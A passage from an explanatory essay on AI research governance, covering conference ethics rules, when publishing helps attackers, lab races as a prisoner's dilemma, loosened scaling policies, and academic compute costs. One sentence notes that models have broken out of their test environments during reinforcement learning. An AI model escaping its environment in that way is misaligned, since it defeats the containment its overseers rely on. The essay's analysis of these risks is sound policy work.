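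| If a reviewer has concerns | Ethics reviewers comment, and program chairs can reject in extreme cases | Ethics review, and a lower score if the problem remains | The conference can refuse to present the work at any point |
| Papers not accepted | Public only if the authors agree | Public only if the authors agree | Public |

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm, a sensible answer to the incentive problem of 2020. Its code of ethics dates from April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The code bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also says that models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards, and that researchers who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. Papers are rarely rejected on ethical grounds. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS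 (2026) adds that authors in past cases received substantial guidance and were invited to revise and resubmit.

ICML's review form lists unaddressed ethical problems as an example of a reason to give a paper the lowest score. However, ICML's *Research Ethics* doesn't require authors to deal fully with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This is fair to someone who speeds up a common algorithm, but developers build the most capable models with general-purpose methods, so the exception covers much of the research that worries people most.

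The journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) also notes that real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers, which makes them hard to attribute to any one paper. It is stricter about papers that present new attacks on AI systems, and expects them to include defenses or other ways to limit the harm.

ICLR includes "potentially harmful insights" among the topics for its optional ethics statement. But authors who withdraw a paper after the submission deadline can't remove it from the public website. So a researcher who learns from a reviewer that a finding is dangerous can't take it back. ICLR could reduce this risk by letting its chairs hide a paper during an ethics review. The organisers planned to review ICLR's code of ethics every year at first, but the last review date given in the code is August 2020.

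Conferences can change their rules much faster under pressure. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR requires authors to describe their use of AI and limits each author to 20 papers, while the ethics statement is still optional. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, went further by limiting authors to five submissions each, making submissions public under the authors' names, and asking for a video of an author explaining each paper. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

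The conference adopted these rules because of a surge in AI-assisted papers, not because of the risks of AI. They show that a conference can act quickly, but that doing so may achieve little. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions, and the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665 in November 2026. There might have been even more without the limit, and the videos may still help reviewers find authors who don't understand their own work.

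### When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Conferences leave most decisions about sensitive results to the researchers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest weighing how much publication would help people who want to misuse a result against how much it would help people who want to prevent misuse. This balance differs from field to field.

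The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. The most capable attackers would have found it anyway, and beginners can't use it. How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew about the danger, whether a good defense exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
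|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it out over the internet |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the locks, one building at a time |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine, if one is possible |
| The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium | Almost nothing, since it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker |

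Shevlane and Dafoe observe that AI researchers borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security, where publication often favours defenders. They think AI misuse is usually harder to defend against because it can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit as they would a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would aid misuse more than it would help prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases.

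The case for disclosing software flaws promptly depends on quick patches. Since 2020, Project Glasswing has found flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them, so the case is now weaker where nobody is available to write the patch.

Researchers often justify publishing a result by arguing that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this argument and suggest asking what the whole field should decide, because otherwise every researcher can give the same excuse, as can every developer who releases model weights. They note that their analysis considers only security. Open research also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a result that helps attackers a little may still be worth publishing.

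### Should the Grover team have published?

In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that writes fake news articles, to understand the threat and help people guard against it. The team published the paper with the code for building the model. At first they gave the weights of the larger version to researchers who asked by email, and several months later they released the weights to everyone.

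Some governments could probably have built such a model themselves, so they gained little. Less skilled propagandists would have gained more from the code, and those who couldn't afford to train a model would have gained most from the weights. Among those countering propaganda, large platforms such as Facebook employed many AI researchers, so they were likely to discover the main ideas without help, while smaller websites and academics had more to learn.

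The strongest argument for publishing was that Grover could also detect fake articles. But when the team removed the articles it caught, the detector was worse at recognising the rest, unless it was trained on many new examples. Propagandists with a copy of the detector could filter their own articles in the same way, to choose ones that would get past it.

By this test, the paper was probably worth publishing, because it warned people about the threat and was hard to misuse without the code or the weights. Sharing the weights by email was also a reasonable compromise. A freely available detector is harder to justify. Such judgements soon go out of date, though. Withholding Grover today would protect nobody, because anyone can now download far more capable models.

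### Can safety research do harm?

Shevlane and Dafoe focus mainly on knowledge that attackers can use. Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has described another danger, that research on a safeguard may reassure people too much. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he was somewhat worried his paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering", and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

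The paper reported the limits of filtering, but O'Brien now thinks it should have emphasised that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models. He also regrets a footnote that played down the risk from search tools on the grounds that people can use them without a model. He says he relied too much on his experience of chatbots in the summer of 2025. A year later, he got tremendous help from Claude agents that ran his experiments day and night, even though he already knew how to program.

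One reader, who had seen few developers of open-weight models mention filtering at all, asked which companies O'Brien meant. Moonshot is the obvious candidate, because headlines about Kimi K3.1 Pro emphasised how much its hacking ability had been cut rather than how much remained. But O'Brien gave no example of a company that had neglected a better safeguard because of his paper, so the harm he describes remains only a possibility.

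An ethics review at a conference would probably have missed this problem, because reviewers look for harmful applications and this study was about preventing them. It also disclosed its limits, as conferences ask. Reviewers of safety papers could therefore also ask what would happen if a developer relied on the method alone. Authors should put the answer in the abstract, since many people who decide how to release a model won't read much further.

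Future models may learn from safety research too. Unless developers filter their data, they will train models on detailed accounts of failures such as the incident involving Hugging Face. Nobody knows how much these accounts would help a misaligned model. Keeping them secret would also withhold them from people trying to prevent the next incident. Developers could instead leave the most detailed accounts out of the training data, though this would make the models somewhat less useful for safety research.

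## What stops labs and universities from making these changes?

A developer that leaves accounts of AI failures out of its training data may end up with a slightly less useful model, while its competitors give up nothing. Data filtering, delayed training and restricted release all have drawbacks of this kind, which fall on the developer even though everyone benefits from a safer model. Universities worry less about losing customers, but they have few chips, little access to the labs' models and too few people who can judge the results.

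### Two labs deciding whether to wait

Suppose two labs are about equally advanced. Each can delay its next model to improve security, or proceed. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a lab, counting both its profits and the risk of a disaster.

| | Lab B delays | Lab B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A delays | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A proceeds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

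Lab A does better by proceeding whatever lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B delays, and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. B faces the same choice, so both labs proceed and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither lab is reckless.

Verification can change the result. Suppose the labs agree to delay, and a lab that catches the other cheating resumes work at once, so that the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. If the chance of catching a cheat is d, secretly proceeding is worth on average

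d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worth less than keeping it once the chance of detection, d, is above 1/3. Even a mediocre inspection system would be enough. But a secret lead might be worth far more than 4, for example if the first lab to automate AI research could stay ahead permanently. If the lead is worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9d, and d has to exceed 7/9, or about 78%, to deter it. False alarms also weaken the agreement, because a lab that expects to be wrongly accused gains less from keeping it.

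In some cases inspection can't make the agreement work. If A discovers the cheating only after B has trained its model, A can resume work but can't take away B's lead. If a third lab that never agreed keeps working, the two labs that wait get only 0.5 each, less than they would get by racing. And a lab that thinks the danger is small may prefer racing to waiting together, in which case it won't sign.

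### What the labs would want from one another

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) sets out similar requirements for a meaningful slowdown. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

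Anthropic thinks AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and the equipment has many ordinary uses. Rivals can verify an agreement, as they did with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but the infrastructure and trust behind such treaties took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its analysis of the statement, puts the lack of time to build these first among the obstacles.

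One lab could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change which lab is in front. Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that his position was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Quartz notes that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially filed to sell shares to the public that same week. A company in that position has an obvious reason to say it will pause only if its rivals do. But a lab that sincerely wanted to slow down would set the same condition, so the condition doesn't reveal much about motives.

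The argument is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effects of two steps Anthropic recently took. The six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for AI research would do more. If the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

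If those estimates are roughly right, a lab can take some precautions alone without falling far behind, but those precautions give everyone else very little extra time. In Lifland's model, even the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei wants the law to require would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

By the end of November 2026 the heads of both leading labs were asking for limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. If both companies mean it, they would rather wait together than race, as in the example, but they lack a way to trust each other.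 However, such statements are easy to make, and the details are unsettled. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three different proposals, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

### Can one lab pull the others upward?

Amodei has long believed that a careful lab can improve its competitors' practices without any agreement between them, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that publishes a safety technique lets others adopt it. A reputation for responsible practices also attracts employees, and rivals then copy the practices to compete for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested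 in the practice. He has seen customers and journalists have a similar effect.

In the two-lab example, a lab gains more from delaying because recruits and customers reward it for taking care. If a good reputation were worth 2 to lab A, delaying would give it 5 when B delays and 2 when B proceeds. In each case, that is more than A would get by proceeding, so A would delay without any inspection.

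Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy their rivals' safety practices. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use classifiers like its own to block help with biological weapons. OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Embedded evaluators are a more recent example, although OpenAI's terms were narrower than Anthropic's. Companies seem to copy most readily when a practice takes few resources or consists mostly of documents. None of these examples involved a company giving up a lead of several months because a rival had done so.

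Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more power to make others improve, staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this concession undermines the argument. He writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. If the safety practices at the top are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race. Amodei also admits that the method works from second place, only less powerfully, so Anthropic could have much of the influence without leading, though nobody has measured how much weaker that influence would be.

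Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but warns that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice without caring about it. The company that lost the candidate would then overestimate how much recruits value that practice. The mechanism also depends on candidates knowing what a company does. They can tell whether it publishes safety research but are unlikely to know how well it isolates its training runs from the internet.

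Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as competition with China allowed.

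The two men disagree most about how hard alignment is. If researchers can learn within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI safe, good practice at a few American companies might be enough. If they need a decade, no company can gain that much time by setting an example. Small experiments can't settle which is true, and the labs' record over the past two years gives reason to doubt that voluntary promises will last a decade.

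### How promises changed under pressure

Anthropic's October 2024 policy maintained the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the stronger protections, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

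Anthropic's stated reason is close to the two-lab example. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before the promise had been tested.

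Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had expected its capability thresholds to create agreement about danger, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Politicians had also become less interested in safety rules. Some of the protections that the most capable models would need may be impossible for one company to provide alone. A RAND report describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

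What Anthropic still promises depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them overall, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

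The middle row is a promise to cooperate if others do, which makes sense in the two-lab example. The promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about its competitors, so it depends on the verification that nobody has built. The table has no row for competitors that are level with Anthropic and careless. People would most want to know what the company will do in that case, and the policy leaves it free to choose. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can always pause if it thinks it should.

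Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones, but they were easy to read as an unconditional promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company is now "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credits it for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking them later.

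Smaller changes had already loosened the policy. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months. It argued that frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing, which is plausible. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Other changes made the policy stricter. The 2026 version added regular risk reports and public safety goals, and an April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, ask for outside review of those reports.

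OpenAI made allowance for rivals with weaker safeguards in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. Its framework lets the company adjust its own safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are better than none, but the last could be a very low standard if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

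Fortune (2025) contrasted the new framework with OpenAI's earlier position that it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk". This slightly overstates the difference, because the new levels describe what a model can do, and OpenAI still requires safeguards that reduce the resulting risk enough. If a model has Critical hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached that level. It paused some work but let some Astra training continue in environments that met its new security rules. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model broadly two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

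OpenAI did strengthen its protections in those four weeks, and its framework did not permanently bar the release of such a model. But the company wrote the Critical standard, decided when it had met it and released the product, all within a month. A lab under commercial pressure will find it hard to judge itself strictly on such a schedule.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks despite commercial pressure, which shows that a lab can slow down without an agreement, at least after an alarming incident. The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion. Some people online suspected that labs might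 start using "paused for safety" to explain away training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

### What an experiment costs a university

Universities could test many of the proposed changes without waiting for the labs. Their first problem is computing. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, that comes to

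6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

An H100, a chip widely used for AI training, can do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 16,000 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run costs about $32,000. The same method gives rough costs for other runs:

| Training run | Operations | Hours on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM's main experiment: 0.8 billion weights, 16 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10^19 | 53 | $110 |
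| Midtraining only: 6.9 billion weights, 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1,400 | $2,900 |
| Full training: 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10^22 | 16,000 | $32,000 |
| Pretraining the larger Olmo 3: 32 billion weights, 5.5 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 | 730,000 | $1.5 million |
| A run at the threshold in California's law | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The larger Olmo 3 model took a little over six weeks to pretrain on 1,024 chips, or about 2.8 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. At that speed, the $32,000 run would cost about $45,000. The table also leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the cost of preparing the data.

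To test a filter, researchers need at least two models, one trained with it and one without, which brings the cost to $64,000. To find out whether the difference is due to chance, they might train three of each, for about $190,000. Tice and colleagues, for example, did not do these repeat runs in their study of alignment pretraining.

A university group with a good grant can therefore afford much of the useful work. Testing new ways to filter tokens or separate subjects on small models costs a few hundred dollars a run. Testing midtraining data costs about $3,000 if researchers start from a published snapshot, and attacking a finished model costs less than $100. Researchers can also train models of different sizes, as the GRAM team did, to see whether a safeguard gets stronger or weaker as model size increases.

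A run of 10^26 operations costs over 4,000 times as much as the run with 6.9 billion weights. No ordinary research grant covers that, so academics can't test directly whether a filter still works on a model that can combine facts from hundreds of papers. They also can't study the reinforcement learning runs in which models have broken out of their test environments. The best substitute is a trend across small models, but extrapolating it to runs this large is risky because new abilities can appear suddenly.

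Many academics can't easily afford even the mid-priced runs in the table. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that academics typically had one to eight chips at a time. The $32,000 run would take 82 uninterrupted days on eight H100s. The team also showed that careful tuning helps, estimating that four chips could train a model with 1 billion weights in 18 days, compared with the 64 chips its developers used for three days.

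Public computing programmes can close part of the gap. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot that lets academics apply for computing time contributed by government agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. A group with the whole machine to itself could in principle finish the run with 6.9 billion weights in about three hours. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole machine for nearly a year and a half. Public computers of this size can let many groups run medium-sized experiments, but they can't reproduce frontier training.

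### Access, credit and people

Even with more chips, academics couldn't see the labs' internal work, including the unpublished results behind Anthropic's decision not to rely on filtering. They also can't compare snapshots of a closed model, or work out which documents caused a behaviour when the developer keeps its training data secret. Open-weight models help a great deal, and fully open models such as Olmo 3 help more, but both may behave differently from the models that the labs use internally.

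A frontier lab could fix part of this with little effort by publishing test scores with and without filtering, as Moonshot did. Researchers would learn more from those scores than from another small experiment. But publishing them would give competitors a hint about the lab's data, and the lab might have to admit that a safeguard didn't work.

Academic career incentives are another obstacle. Researchers need accepted papers, and a new method is easier to present as a contribution than a careful replication, even though replication is what this field most needs. Studies of alignment pretraining, for example, still have conflicting results on whether it should start early, but a group that spent $190,000 to settle the question might only confirm the original result. The same incentives reward encouraging headlines, which can mislead developers, as Kyle O'Brien's regret about how people read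 *Deep Ignorance* shows. Ethics review helps with harmful applications but doesn't encourage replication.

Conferences could set aside space for repeated experiments and review the plan for each one before the researchers know the result. Funders could pay for a second team to repeat an experiment when they pay for the first. Neither change needs a new technique, but a conference that acted alone would still depend on hiring committees to give researchers credit for repeating experiments.

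All of these plans need reviewers, and there are too few. The 1,665 submissions listed for the STOC theory conference would need about 5,000 reviews if each paper had three. AI makes papers faster to write, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the experiment supports the conclusion. In AI safety, the same few experts are also in demand as lab auditors, government testers and embedded evaluators. Giving each of the roughly five frontier labs a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would take 30 people, and they would need to understand training, security and biology as well as how to test a model.

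Higher pay would attract more people, but training them takes years, and higher pay doesn't solve the conflicts of interest that arise when experts move between the labs and the organisations that check them. Automated review could take over routine checks, such as whether code reproduces the reported numbers, but it is less suitable for judging the safety of models similar to the one doing the review.

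### Which barriers money can remove

The obstacles call for different remedies, and a funder who treats them all as a lack of money will be disappointed.

| Barrier | Change it holds back | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips for repeated medium-sized runs | Independent tests of filtering, GRAM and alignment pretraining | Money |
| Too few people to check reports and write patches | Restricted release that gives defenders time | Money |
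| Too few qualified assessors and reviewers | Embedded evaluation and better conference review | Money, followed by years of training |
| Little credit for repeating experiments | Reliable evidence about training methods | Coordination among conferences, funders and universities |
| Fear that competitors will carry on | Checkpoints before training, and long waits before internal use | Coordination with verification, or a law that binds every competitor |
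| Lawsuits over copied material | Full records of training data | Clearer copyright law |
| Labs can change their own rules and dismiss assessors | Binding safety frameworks and independent checks | Law |
| Ambiguous tests of dangerous abilities | Any checkpoint that depends on a capability threshold | Better measurement |

The first barrier is the cheapest to remove. A $10 million fund would pay for about 300 training runs at $32,000 each, enough for about 50 experiments that each compare two groups of three models. The whole fund would be less than a tenth of the computing cost of one training run of 10^26 operations.

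Competition is a harder obstacle because each lab's best choice depends on what the others do. Within one country, a law can replace trust between companies. If the US government could block every American lab from training without adequate security, Anthropic and OpenAI would no longer need to inspect each other, though officials would still have to inspect both. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so a new law could also make clear that companies may agree on safety delays. But Congress can't bind a Chinese lab, so the options there are an agreement with inspections or measures such as export controls, which slow a competitor without its consent.

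Almost all the other changes depend on better measurement. A regulator can't enforce a threshold if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and labs can't verify that they have met the same standard if their tests give different answers. In Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology, the models improved faster than the study could finish, so money alone may not be enough to improve measurement. A waiting period before release would help by giving slow experiments time to finish while the model they tested was still the newest.
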